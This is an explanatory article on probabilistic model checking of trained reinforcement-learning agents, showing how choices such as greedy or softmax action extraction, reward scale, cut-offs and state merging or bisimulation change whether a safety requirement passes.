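# Verifying trained agents through Markov models: how the choice of abstraction changes the verdict

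## How a trained agent is turned into a model that can be checked

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for computing how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model in which every chance event has an explicit probability, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then analyzes the model and returns a probability or a yes or no. PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers.

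The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To discourage unsafe behavior, a designer can subtract points for every collision, but the agent then trades collisions off against progress, as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, and the penalty puts no firm limit on the probability of a collision. A model checker can test such a limit after training, but it cannot take in the agent directly. The agent is usually a neural network, and the checker needs a Markov model, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. Converting the agent into such a model takes several decisions, and the same agent can pass under one set of decisions and fail under another.

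### States, policies and chains

One example of a trained agent is a patrol robot that walks along a raised path. At each step it has two actions, "stay on path" and "step off". If it steps off, it falls and stays down. In training, the robot learned a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. The Q-value is 5 for staying on the path and 0 for stepping off. The robot's owner requires the probability of a fall within 100 steps to be at most 0.01. The verdict is the answer to whether a requirement like this one is met.

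The two Q-values rank the actions, and the robot's policy determines which one it takes. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution and so may pick different actions on two visits to the same state.

The robot's surroundings form a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov model that leaves some choices open. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each action available in a state, a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "fallen" or "goal" mark the states that a requirement refers to. The patrol robot's MDP needs only two states, on the path and fallen. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives a slightly richer example,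 a robot on a small grid. When the robot tries to move east from one square, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

A Markov chain leaves no choices open: each state has exactly one distribution over next states. Fixing a policy inside an MDP produces the induced chain. If the policy $\pi$ is deterministic, the chain moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with the probability that the MDP assigns to that move under the action $\pi(s)$. If the policy is stochastic, every action counts in proportion to how often the policy picks it:

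$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s').$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain neighbouring state with probability 0.2. The resulting Markov chain makes that move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The construction assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. An agent that carries information from step to step fits only if the modeller includes its memory in the state.

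### How a model checker gets its number

Modellers often write requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The formula $P_{\leq 0.01}(\lozenge\, collision)$ means that the agent eventually collides with probability at most 0.01; the diamond stands for "eventually". The formula $P_{\geq 0.99}(\neg collision\ U\ goal)$ means that with probability at least 0.99 the agent reaches its goal without colliding on the way; the U stands for "until". In PRISM's notation, the letter F replaces the diamond, and a limit on the number of steps can follow it. An example in PRISM's manual page *Property specification* limits the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units. Written the same way, the patrol robot's requirement is `P<=0.01 [ F<=100 "fallen" ]`. If the modeller replaces the threshold with `=?`, the checker returns the probability itself, which can then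 be compared with any threshold.

The requirement must include a step limit, because an agent with a small but constant chance of falling at each step will almost certainly fall if it walks forever, however well it does over the first hundred steps.

To see the calculation, suppose that the grid robot keeps trying to move east until it succeeds. It has succeeded after one step with probability 0.6. For two steps the checker adds the chance of a failure followed by a success, 0.4 × 0.6, which gives 0.84, and for three steps the figure is 0.936. In general, the probability of reaching a target within $k$ steps is an average of the probabilities of reaching it within $k-1$ steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely each next state is:

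$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

Target states have the value 1 throughout, and all other states start at $x_0 = 0$. A requirement about 100 steps takes 100 rounds of this sum. With no step limit, the values no longer depend on $k$, and the checker solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For the grid robot the equation is $x = 0.6 + 0.4x$, so $x = 1$, which means the robot eventually gets east with probability 1. In an MDP, the checker also takes the largest or smallest value over the available actions in each round. This procedure, called value iteration, gives the maximum or minimum probability over all policies.

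Without a step limit, the checker also needs a rule for when to stop. By default, PRISM stops once the largest relative change between two rounds drops below one in a million, according to its manual page *Solution methods and options*. If a model converges slowly, this rule can stop the calculation too early. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes an MDP with 41 states on which PRISM returned about 0.1943 when the correct answer was 0.5. Interval iteration runs the calculation twice, once from below and once from above, so that the true value lies between the two results. PRISM now offers this as an option, and Storm can solve many properties in exact arithmetic, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020).

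The precision setting alone can change a verdict. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game and finds that the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. Loosening Storm's precision from one in a million to 0.1 lowers the computed probability to 0.5815, so a requirement of at least 0.6 would pass with the first setting and fail with the second. The patrol robot's calculation does not have this problem, because it ends after exactly 100 rounds.

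### From the network to the verdict

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm, and much of the later work in this area uses it. The user supplies a trained policy, an MDP of the environment in PRISM's language and a requirement. The tool then builds the induced Markov chain and Storm checks it against the requirement, with a choice involved at each stage.

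Someone first has to build the environment model. COOL-MC lets the user train an agent in one environment and verify it in another. It assumes no formal relation between the two, so the user must establish whether they match. In a game with published rules, the modeller can write the rules down. A chain built from such rules and the network's choices is a derived model. The modeller can instead build a learned model by recording the agent at work, counting how often each state follows each other state, and using the frequencies as probabilities. This requires no access to the network's internals, but the records may lack rare events altogether.

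The model also needs to include pedestrians, other vehicles and opponents. The modeller can give their actions fixed probabilities, or leave their choices open so that the checker considers the best and worst they could do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue that an MDP cannot faithfully represent actors with their own aims. They use stochastic games instead, which are Markov models where the open choices belong to players with different aims.

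The modeller must also decide how much detail a state should hold. A robot's position is continuous, but the checkers discussed here work on a finite list of states, so the modeller has to divide the path into pieces. State aggregation means merging several concrete states into one abstract state. Even when the list is already finite, a modeller may merge some states to save memory or to imitate a cheap sensor. COOL-MC has two ways to coarsen a policy's input, and they produce different kinds of model. Suppose a taxi's sensor cannot tell fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. Feature remapping gives the network one representative level for all three, so the network returns one action and the model is still a Markov chain. Feature abstraction instead allows every action that the network would choose at any of the three levels. This leaves some choices open, so the model is an MDP with a best and a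 worst case.

Once the states are defined, the tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds to the chain only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for every new state until none remain. In one taxi example, this reduced an MDP of 8,576 states to a chain of 252. The number of layers in the network doesn't matter in principle, because the tool uses only the network's outputs. The check is limited by the size of the environment, and it failed on a 12-by-12 grid with two moving obstacles, where the chain reached about three million states.

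When queried, the network returns scores or probabilities, and the modeller must decide how to turn these into actions. For the patrol robot, this choice matters most. Greedy extraction models the agent as always taking its highest-valued or most probable action. Softmax extraction models it as choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The 2022 version of COOL-MC used greedy extraction even for stochastic policies. Gross and Spieker later extended it to follow every action with a probability above zero.

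Smaller decisions at this stage also affect which policy is checked. If the agent's highest-scoring action is unavailable in a state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. That action becomes part of the policy being checked, even though training may not have favoured it. More such decisions are needed when the agent is a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a written prompt, pass it to the model, and parse the reply into an action, using a default action if the reply makes no sense. They also fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The verdict therefore applies to the language model together with those prompts, that parser and those seeds.

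*COOL-MC* (Gross, March 2026), a study named after the tool, illustrates the whole sequence. Gross trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition between 0 (failed) and 9 (excellent), and every year the agent decides whether to leave it alone, carry out minor or major work, or replace it, within a budget that renews every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for the failure requirement has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. Storm calculated a probability of 0.0355 that any bridge fails, while the optimal probability is 0. The agent therefore meets a limit of 0.05, which Gross gives as an example, but would exceed a limit of 0.01. Gross trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, which ordinarily yields a stochastic policy, but checked it as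 a deterministic one. Gross states that the deterioration rates are partly invented, so the result does not predict the failure risk of actual bridges.

### What a verdict is about

The figure of 0.0355 applies to a model of one policy, extracted in one way, in one written environment. People who read such a figure usually want to know about the deployed agent, meaning the robot on its path or the software that schedules the repairs. A checker can also establish a broader claim about every agent the model allows.

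This broader claim arises whenever the model is an MDP that leaves the agent's choices open. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* states that a bound on an MDP is true only if it holds for all possible policies. In the board game of Volk and colleagues, the strategy that is best for winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.7726, while the maximum over all strategies is 0.9121. An upper limit of 0.8 on that probability would therefore hold for the chain that models this player but fail for the MDP.

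If every agent the model allows passes, the deployed agent passes too, provided that it is one of them and the environment model is right. To get this guarantee, modellers often build an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. A method is sound if its "safe" verdict on the model implies that the modelled system is safe. A fail is much less informative, because the real agent may never behave in the way that caused it. An MDP of the patrol robot with both actions left open includes a robot that steps off at the first opportunity, so a fail on that MDP reveals little about the robot the owner has trained.

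A result about the model needs a separate argument before it applies to the deployed agent. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) checks decision trees that imitate the agents' neural networks, rather than the networks themselves, and the trees disagree with the networks about 2% of the time. The method's treatment of the trees' leaves and its estimate of what neighbouring agents do add further approximation, so the paper calls what it verifies a "probabilistic abstraction".

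Even a model that copies the network perfectly may misrepresent the environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about agents that write software, calls the difference between an environment model and the real world the model gap. It distinguishes this from the requirement gap, which is the difference between the written requirement and what people actually want. If the patrol robot's path is windy, a model without wind has a model gap. Adding wind will not close the requirement gap that exists if the owner wants a robot that never falls but the requirement covers only the first 100 steps.

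### Where these methods stand

Induced chains are one of several ways to verify a trained policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) classifies verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover a single decision or a whole course of events, and how strong a guarantee they give.

The second axis, which separates step-wise from multi-step methods, best explains why Markov models are used. Step-wise methods examine one decision at a time. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the verifier must show that no sensor error within a given range would make the network choose "forward". This needs no model of the environment, and the tools for it are the most mature in the field. But a policy can be robust at each step and still fail over a long run because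 small errors compound. Multi-step methods include the environment and follow events over time, which takes much more computation. A step-wise check of the patrol robot could establish whether sensor noise ever makes the network prefer "step off" to "stay on path". Checking the requirement about 100 steps takes a multi-step method, such as the induced chain.

Probabilistic model checking does not fit neatly on the first axis. The survey's probabilistic methods mostly gain speed by giving up certainty, for instance by sampling runs and attaching a confidence level to the result. Storm covers every reachable state of the chain, as a formal method would. The probability it reports, here 0.0355, comes from chance events in the model and does not measure confidence in the result.

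Marzari and colleagues also observe that most of the methods they cover analyze an abstraction of the loop between policy and environment, and that interpreting the guarantee requires knowing which parts of the loop the abstraction preserves. They leave open whether guarantees should concern the policy, the closed loop of policy and environment, or a whole set of possible environments. Their point about abstraction already applies to the patrol robot's two Q-values. Greedy extraction preserves only their order, so 5 and 0 give the same chain as 5 and 4.9. Softmax extraction also preserves the difference between them, but scales it by a temperature that the Q-values do not determine.

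## What theory says about sampled and greedy actions

### The softmax formula and its temperature

Softmax extraction turns the scores of the available actions into probabilities. If $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's Q-value for action $a$ in state $s$, and $T$ is the temperature, the modelled agent picks $a$ with probability

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T)},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. These probabilities then take the place of $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the formula for the induced chain.

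Only the differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to every score in a state multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally. For the patrol robot the difference is 5, so it steps off the path with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(5/T)}.$$

At a temperature of 1, $p$ is about 0.0067, or one step in 149. As the temperature approaches zero, so does $p$, and the softmax model approaches the greedy one. At a very high temperature, the robot steps off almost half the time because what it has learned barely affects its choice.

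A robot that steps off at any point stays down, so the probability of a fall within 100 steps is $1-(1-p)^{100}$. The same two Q-values then give these results:

| Extraction | Chance of stepping off, per step | Chance of a fall within 100 steps | Verdict (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | pass |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.0067 | 0.49 | fail |
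| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.076 | 0.9996 | fail |

The verdict changes at a temperature of about 0.54, and nothing in the Q-values indicates which side of that line is the right one.

### Why the scale of the rewards matters

The scale of rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change what the agent should prefer, but it multiplies every Q-value by ten, because a Q-value is an expected sum of rewards. The patrol robot's Q-values become 50 and 0, but their order is unchanged, so greedy extraction produces the same chain.

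At a temperature of 2, multiplying the rewards by ten cuts the softmax chain's chance of stepping off from 0.076 to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per step. The chance of a fall within 100 steps drops from 0.9996 to about one in 700 million, so the verdict changes from a clear fail to a clear pass. Dividing the temperature by ten has exactly the same effect, so a temperature means little unless the modeller also states the scale of the rewards.

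Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version of this, identifying which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of policy unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves optimal policies unchanged but generally alters softmax policies. Only two kinds of change, alone or combined, leave softmax policies unchanged. The first is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number and adds to the reward for each move the discounted number of the new state minus the number of the old one. This shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax formula. The second redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse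 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for any temperature.

These results apply to exact values. Retraining a network on the larger rewards may well produce a different policy, because training algorithms are sensitive to reward scale, so the greedy model could change too.

### Requirements without a step limit

Because exponentials are always positive, softmax at any temperature above zero gives every available action some probability. The induced chain can therefore move from one state to another whenever some action in the MDP can make that move. Training changes only the probabilities of these transitions, not which ones are possible.

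When a requirement has no step limit, this can make eventual failure certain. Suppose that the MDP has a finite number $m$ of states and that from every one of them some sequence of actions could lead to failure. Then each state has a path to failure of at most $m$ steps, which the softmax chain follows with probability above zero. Let $d$ be the smallest of these probabilities, which is still above zero because there are only finitely many. From any state, the agent's chance of avoiding failure for the next $m$ steps is at most $1-d$. Its chance of avoiding failure for $jm$ steps is therefore at most $(1-d)^j$, which shrinks to zero as $j$ grows, so the agent eventually fails with probability 1.

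The temperature affects only how long failure takes. The patrol robot falls after 149 steps on average at a temperature of 1, and after about 22,000 steps at 0.5. The greedy chain keeps only one action per state, so it may contain no path to failure, and the probability of failure is then 0. Gross and Spieker found such a difference, with probabilities of 0 and 1, in the video game Crazy Climber.

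Many environments also contain places from which failure is impossible, such as a goal where the run ends. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the standard fact that covers both cases, which is that a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a group of states it cannot leave and then visits every state in that group again and again. Failure has probability 1 if every such group the chain can reach contains a failure state. Whether this probability is 0, 1 or in between therefore depends only on the support, meaning which moves have a probability above zero. Model checkers use this, and *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that a simple graph analysis finds the states that cannot reach the target.

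Suppose that each time the patrol robot stays on the path, it has a 0.01 chance of reaching a docking station, where it stops for good. Its probability of ever falling is then about 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0045 at 0.5, and it decreases smoothly to 0 as the temperature approaches 0. Without the dock, the probability is 1 at every positive temperature but jumps to 0 in the greedy model. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) helps explain the difference. The probability of reaching a target is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, so it changes smoothly as long as no arrow appears or disappears. Softmax extraction loses arrows only in the limit of zero temperature, so a jump can occur only there.

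If a softmax agent runs indefinitely and failure is always reachable, it will fail a safety requirement that has no step limit, however well it was trained. The result therefore reflects the environment rather than the training. The modeller can learn more by setting a step limit or computing the average time to failure.

### Requirements with a step limit

The two extractions can give nearly the same answer over a limited number of steps. Let $e$ be an upper bound, across all states, on the probability that the softmax agent picks a non-greedy action. To compare the chains, we can imagine a greedy agent and a softmax agent running side by side from the same state.

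In each state, first draw the softmax agent's action. With probability at least $1-e$ it is the greedy action, so the two agents do the same thing. When they do, let a single roll of the dice decide how the environment responds to both, so that they land in the same next state. Each agent on its own still behaves exactly as its own chain prescribes. The chance that they choose alike $k$ times in a row is at least $(1-e)^k$, and whenever that happens, either both have failed or neither has. Their probabilities of failure within $k$ steps therefore differ by at most

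$$1-(1-e)^k,$$

which is never more than $ke$. The same bound applies to any other requirement whose outcome depends only on the first $k$ steps.

Probability theorists call this technique coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses it to bound how much a training update can change a policy's performance. Two policies form a coupled pair if their actions differ with at most a fixed probability in every state, and the proof uses the number of times their actions differ before each time step.

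The patrol robot meets the bound exactly, because its only non-greedy action is a fall. In most environments the bound is pessimistic, because a non-greedy action may do no harm or the agent may have time to recover. If an agent takes a non-greedy action on 5% of steps, the bound over 100 steps is 0.994, which rules out almost nothing.

The bound is more useful for working out how low a temperature must be. Suppose that each state has at most $n$ actions and that the best one beats every other by at least $g$. Then $e$ is at most $(n-1)\exp(-g/T)$, and the two models differ by no more than $\eta$ over $k$ steps as long as

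$$T \leq \frac{g}{\ln\left((n-1)k/\eta\right)}.$$

For the patrol robot, with $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the formula gives 0.54, the temperature at which the verdict changed. For 1,000 steps it gives 0.43, and for a million steps 0.27, so the required temperature falls slowly as runs get longer. For a run with no limit, the formula gives no positive temperature, which fits the result about unlimited requirements.

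### Ties and cut-offs

The gap $g$ is zero when two actions tie for the highest score. Softmax then gives both the same probability at every temperature, and as the temperature approaches zero the agent splits its choices evenly between them. A greedy model has to pick one, often by a rule unrelated to training, such as taking the first in the list.

Suppose the patrol path forks. The left branch is safe, while the right branch is shorter but carries a 0.03 chance of a fall, and the time saved makes the two exactly equal in value. If the tie-breaking rule sends the robot left, its probability of falling is 0, which meets a limit of 0.01. If the rule sends it right, the probability is 0.03, and if the robot tosses a fair coin, the probability is 0.015, both of which exceed the limit.

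Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network's outputs, but near-ties cause similar trouble, because a small error in one score or different rounding on another machine can reverse the order. If each score may be off by up to $\delta$, the top action is certain only when its lead exceeds $2\delta$. In *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a system that decides which health data to collect when monitoring influenza. Because near-tied costs can make the single best action an unstable training target, they trained their controller on softmax probabilities, although the planning step still takes the exact minimum.

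Cut-offs cause the opposite problem, since they remove actions that the agent does take. To keep a model small, a modeller might drop every action with a probability below 0.01 and rescale the rest. At a temperature of 1, the patrol robot steps off with probability 0.0067, so the cut-off deletes the fall. The fall probability in the model is then 0, while the agent's true probability of falling over 100 steps is 0.49. By the coupling argument, if a cut-off removes at most a share $c$ of the probability in each state, the error over $k$ steps is at most $1-(1-c)^k$. For a $c$ of 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 0.63. To guarantee an error below 0.001 over the same 100 steps, the modeller would need a $c$ of about 0.00001.

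A safer way to save memory is to send the removed probability to a special state instead of rescaling. The modeller then checks the model twice, counting that state as a failure the first time and as safe the second. The true probability lies between the two results.

Numerical rounding also acts as a cut-off. At a temperature of 0.005, the patrol robot's odds of stepping off are exp(−1000), which standard 64-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The proof that every action has a positive probability does not apply to such a model, and an unlimited check would return 0 instead of 1.

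Sometimes a cut-off is part of the agent. Many language models, for example, draw each word only from the most probable candidates. The Markov model should then include the cut-off, because otherwise it would contain actions that the agent never takes.

### Leaving the choice open

A modeller who does not know the right probabilities can leave them out. Gross and Spieker's method first builds an MDP that contains every action the policy takes with nonzero probability, then weights the actions to produce the induced chain. If the modeller stops before the weighting, the checker can compute the minimum and maximum probability of failure over all ways of choosing among those actions.

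These bounds hold for a large family of agents. Gross notes that, for the properties he checks, policies that always pick the same action in a given state can attain both the minimum and the maximum, so an agent cannot get outside the bounds by randomising. (With a step limit, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain, which value iteration takes into account.) One calculation therefore covers the greedy agent under any tie-breaking rule, the softmax agent at any temperature, and an agent whose temperature changes over time.

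However, the bounds can be very wide. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so the model is the reachable part of the original MDP and doesn't depend on the Q-values. For the patrol robot the bounds are 0 and 1, as they would be for an untrained robot.

The bounds narrow if the modeller has a reason to exclude some actions. For example, the modeller can keep only the actions whose score is within $2\delta$ of the best. The bounds then cover every greedy agent whose scores differ from the learned ones by at most $\delta$, however it breaks ties. With a $\delta$ of 1, only "stay on path" remains for the patrol robot, and both bounds are 0. But this result doesn't apply to a robot that samples, since it can pick one of the excluded actions.

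### Matching the model to the deployed agent

None of these results shows that one extraction is generally better than another. A modeller studying a deployed agent has to find out how that agent picks its actions.

Some agents sample their actions. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its expected reward, usually train a network that outputs a probability for each action. If the deployed program samples from those probabilities, a Markov chain that uses them models the agent's choices exactly, and greedy extraction would model a different agent. The temperature is already fixed in this case, because the softmax that produces the probabilities is part of the network.

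The greedy version of such an agent can be less safe or less successful than the sampling version. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with the goal in the middle. The agent starts at either end with equal probability, and its sensor cannot tell the ends apart. It has learned to go right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The greedy version always goes right, so from the right-hand end it walks into the wall forever, and its overall probability of reaching the goal is only 0.5. The sampling version reaches the goal within ten steps with probability 0.997. Such limited sensors are common enough that Gross and colleagues, in a March 2026 study of hospital platelet stocks, define a policy as a function of what the agent observes rather than of the underlying state.

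Value-based agents learn Q-values and usually take the action with the highest one, so greedy extraction is the natural model. Some keep exploring after training by choosing an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and acting greedily otherwise. The modeller can put this rule directly into the induced chain. If the patrol robot explores on 1% of its steps, it steps off with probability 0.005 per step and falls within 100 steps with probability 0.39. To stay within the limit of 0.01, it could explore on only about one step in 5,000. This figure would be the same if the Q-values were 5 and 4.9, because random exploration does not depend on the gap between them.

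Softmax extraction is harder to justify for a value-based agent. If the deployed program never draws actions from a softmax, the modeller has invented the temperature, and any failure that appears only at high temperatures is an artefact of that invention. The formula is easier to justify when the subject really does choose noisily. Skalse and colleagues point out that some methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour assume softmax choice, and researchers have varied the temperature in a model of human walking. Checking a trained agent at several temperatures can still serve as a stress test, provided the modeller reports it as one.

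Other agents train by sampling but run greedily. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice, found in several software libraries and benchmarks. Engineers need the randomness for exploration but often consider a random controller unreliable, unsafe or hard to trace, so they "switch off" the noise before deployment. Greedy extraction is right for these agents, even though the network still outputs probabilities.

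Montenegro and colleagues studied how much an agent's performance changes when the noise is switched off. In their setting, actions are continuous, like a steering angle, and the training policy adds random noise to a deterministic action. Low noise keeps the training objective close to that of the deployed policy, but learning may become slow or get stuck. A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025), adds limits on expected costs. When noise is added to the policy's parameters or its actions, the gap between the noisy and noiseless versions is at most proportional to the size of the noise times the square root of the number of noisy quantities. An engineer who wants the deployed agent to respect a cost limit can therefore leave a margin during training.

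That result assumes expected costs change gradually as the action or the parameters change. The patrol robot's costs do not, because one of its two actions makes it fall and the other keeps it up. The result also bounds an average cost, which does not by itself bound the probability of failure.

Published verification work differs on whether to treat the policy as deterministic or stochastic. Gross and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a deterministic policy, and the platelet study does the same with its network. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses a stochastic policy and sums over its actions.

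### When safe sampling implies a safe greedy action

For agents that train by sampling and run greedily, it would help to know when the training probabilities guarantee that the greedy action is safe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prove a result of this kind. Suppose that $n$ of the actions in a state are safe. If the policy's total probability on these actions is more than

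$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

then its most probable action is safe.

The $n$ safe actions together have probability greater than $n/(n+1)$, so at least one of them has probability greater than $1/(n+1)$. The unsafe actions together have less than $1/(n+1)$, so each is less likely than that safe action. The threshold is 0.5 with one safe action, 0.67 with two, and 0.9 with nine. The result holds at any positive temperature. The paper assumes that no actions tie for the highest score, but the proof rules out a tie between a safe and an unsafe action, and if two safe actions tie, the greedy action is safe either way.

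Anisimov and colleagues need further conditions to turn this into a guarantee about whole runs. There must be finitely many states and actions. It must be possible to label each action in each state as safe or unsafe, where an action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. Every state with an unsafe action must also have a safe one, and the original policy must already exceed the threshold in all of these states. Finally, the deployed agent must act greedily. Under these conditions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, however long it runs.

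They use the threshold to retrain an agent for a new task without losing its safety on the old one. They compute a range for each network weight such that every network within the ranges meets the threshold, then clip each training update to keep the weights within them. They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice. After ordinary retraining on a new layout, the greedy agent still chose a safe action in 88% of the old layout's risky states, but only 10% of its runs there were safe. With the ranges in place, both figures were 100%.

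A policy below the threshold can still have a safe greedy action, as when it puts probability 0.25 on its one safe action and 0.1875 on each of four unsafe ones. Below the threshold, raising the total probability of the safe actions can also make the greedy action unsafe. In an example from Anisimov and colleagues, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and one unsafe action has 0.40, so the greedy action is safe. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total on the safe actions rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the greedy action is now the unsafe one.

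A safe greedy action does not make sampling safe either. At a temperature of 2, the patrol robot's policy gives staying on the path a probability of 0.924. This is well above the threshold of 0.5, so the greedy version never falls, but the sampling version almost certainly falls within 100 steps. The step-wise checks that Marzari and colleagues describe have the same limitation. In their obstacle example, the network passes if the higher of its scores for "left" and "right" exceeds its score for "forward". Scores of 2.1 for left, 0 for right and 2.0 for forward would pass, but an agent that sampled from them at a temperature of 1 would drive into the obstacle about 45% of the time.

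A sampling agent needs a much stricter condition than a greedy one. If the unsafe actions have a total probability of at most $e$ in every state, the agent takes one within $k$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-e)^k$. For this bound to keep the probability of an unsafe action within 0.01 over 100 steps, the safe actions need a total probability of about 0.9999 in every state, whereas just over 0.5 is enough for a greedy agent with a single safe action.

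## What theory says about merging states

So far, the choice between sampled and greedy actions has not changed the list of states. Merging states shortens the list, and it can change a verdict even when the model's action probabilities match the agent's exactly.

### One merger, three answers

Suppose the patrol path has two entrances, A and B. From A the robot walks onto a plank $m_1$, which holds, and continues to its dock, where it stops for good. From B it walks onto a plank $m_2$, which is rotten, and falls on the next step. The true probability of a fall is 0 from A and 1 from B. The modeller's grid is too coarse to separate the two planks, so the model has a single state $m$ for both.

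One way to describe $m$ is to average. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds an abstract MDP from a function that assigns every original state to an abstract state, together with weights $w(s)$ that add up to 1 within each abstract state. The probability of moving from abstract state $C$ to abstract state $D$ under action $a$ is then

$$\bar P(C,a,D) = \sum_{s \in C} w(s) \sum_{s' \in D} P(s,a,s').$$

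With equal weights, the robot in the model falls from $m$ with probability 0.5, and therefore also from A and B. Both entrances meet a limit of 0.6, although a robot that starts at B always falls. The probability in the model equals $w(m_2)$, so the modeller can get any value from 0 to 1 by choosing the weights.

The modeller can instead leave the choice between the two behaviours of $m$ open, which makes the model an over-approximation. The checker then finds a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 from either entrance. For any limit below 1, the checker correctly does not pass B, but it does not pass A either.

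| Model | Fall probability from A | Fall probability from B | Verdict on A (limit 0.6) | Verdict on B (limit 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planks kept separate | 0 | 1 | pass | fail |
| Planks averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | pass | pass (wrong) |
| Choice left open | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | not shown safe | not shown safe |

### Bisimulation

Some mergers change no answer at all. Larsen and Skou stated the condition for Markov chains in 1989, and Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, presents it as follows. A bisimulation divides the states into classes so that any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class carry the same labels and satisfy

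$$P(s,C) = P(t,C) \quad \text{for every class } C,$$

where $P(s,C)$ is the total probability of moving from $s$ into $C$. The two states may lead to different members of $C$, as long as the totals agree.

To see why this preserves failure probabilities, let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from $s$. For $k=0$ it depends only on the labels, so it is equal throughout each class. Now suppose that $x_{k-1}$ is equal throughout each class, and write $x_{k-1}(C)$ for its value there. For a state that has not yet failed,

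$$x_k(s) = \sum_C P(s,C)\, x_{k-1}(C).$$

Every term on the right is the same for all states in the class of $s$, so $x_k$ is too. The same argument applies to any number of steps, and letting $k$ grow extends it to requirements without a step limit. The modeller can therefore replace each class by one state. The planks cannot be merged this way, because $m_2$ leads to a fall and $m_1$ does not.

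The same holds for every formula in PCTL. Katoen also gives the converse, that two states satisfying the same PCTL formulas are bisimilar. Merging states that are not bisimilar therefore makes the answer to some PCTL formula wrong for at least one of them, though that may not be the formula the modeller wants to check.

*Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007) describes how a program finds the classes. The program starts with a coarse division, for instance by grouping states that have the same set of labels. If states in a group have different probabilities of moving into some other group, it splits the group by those probabilities. It repeats this until no group needs splitting.

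A difference in one state can prevent many others from being merged. Suppose the patrol robot walks round a ring of 100 squares, moving forward one square per step, with the same small chance of falling on each. The program puts all 100 squares into one class. If one square is icier than the rest, the program separates it from the others. It then separates the square before it, because only that square leads directly to the icy one, and continues round the ring until every square is its own class.

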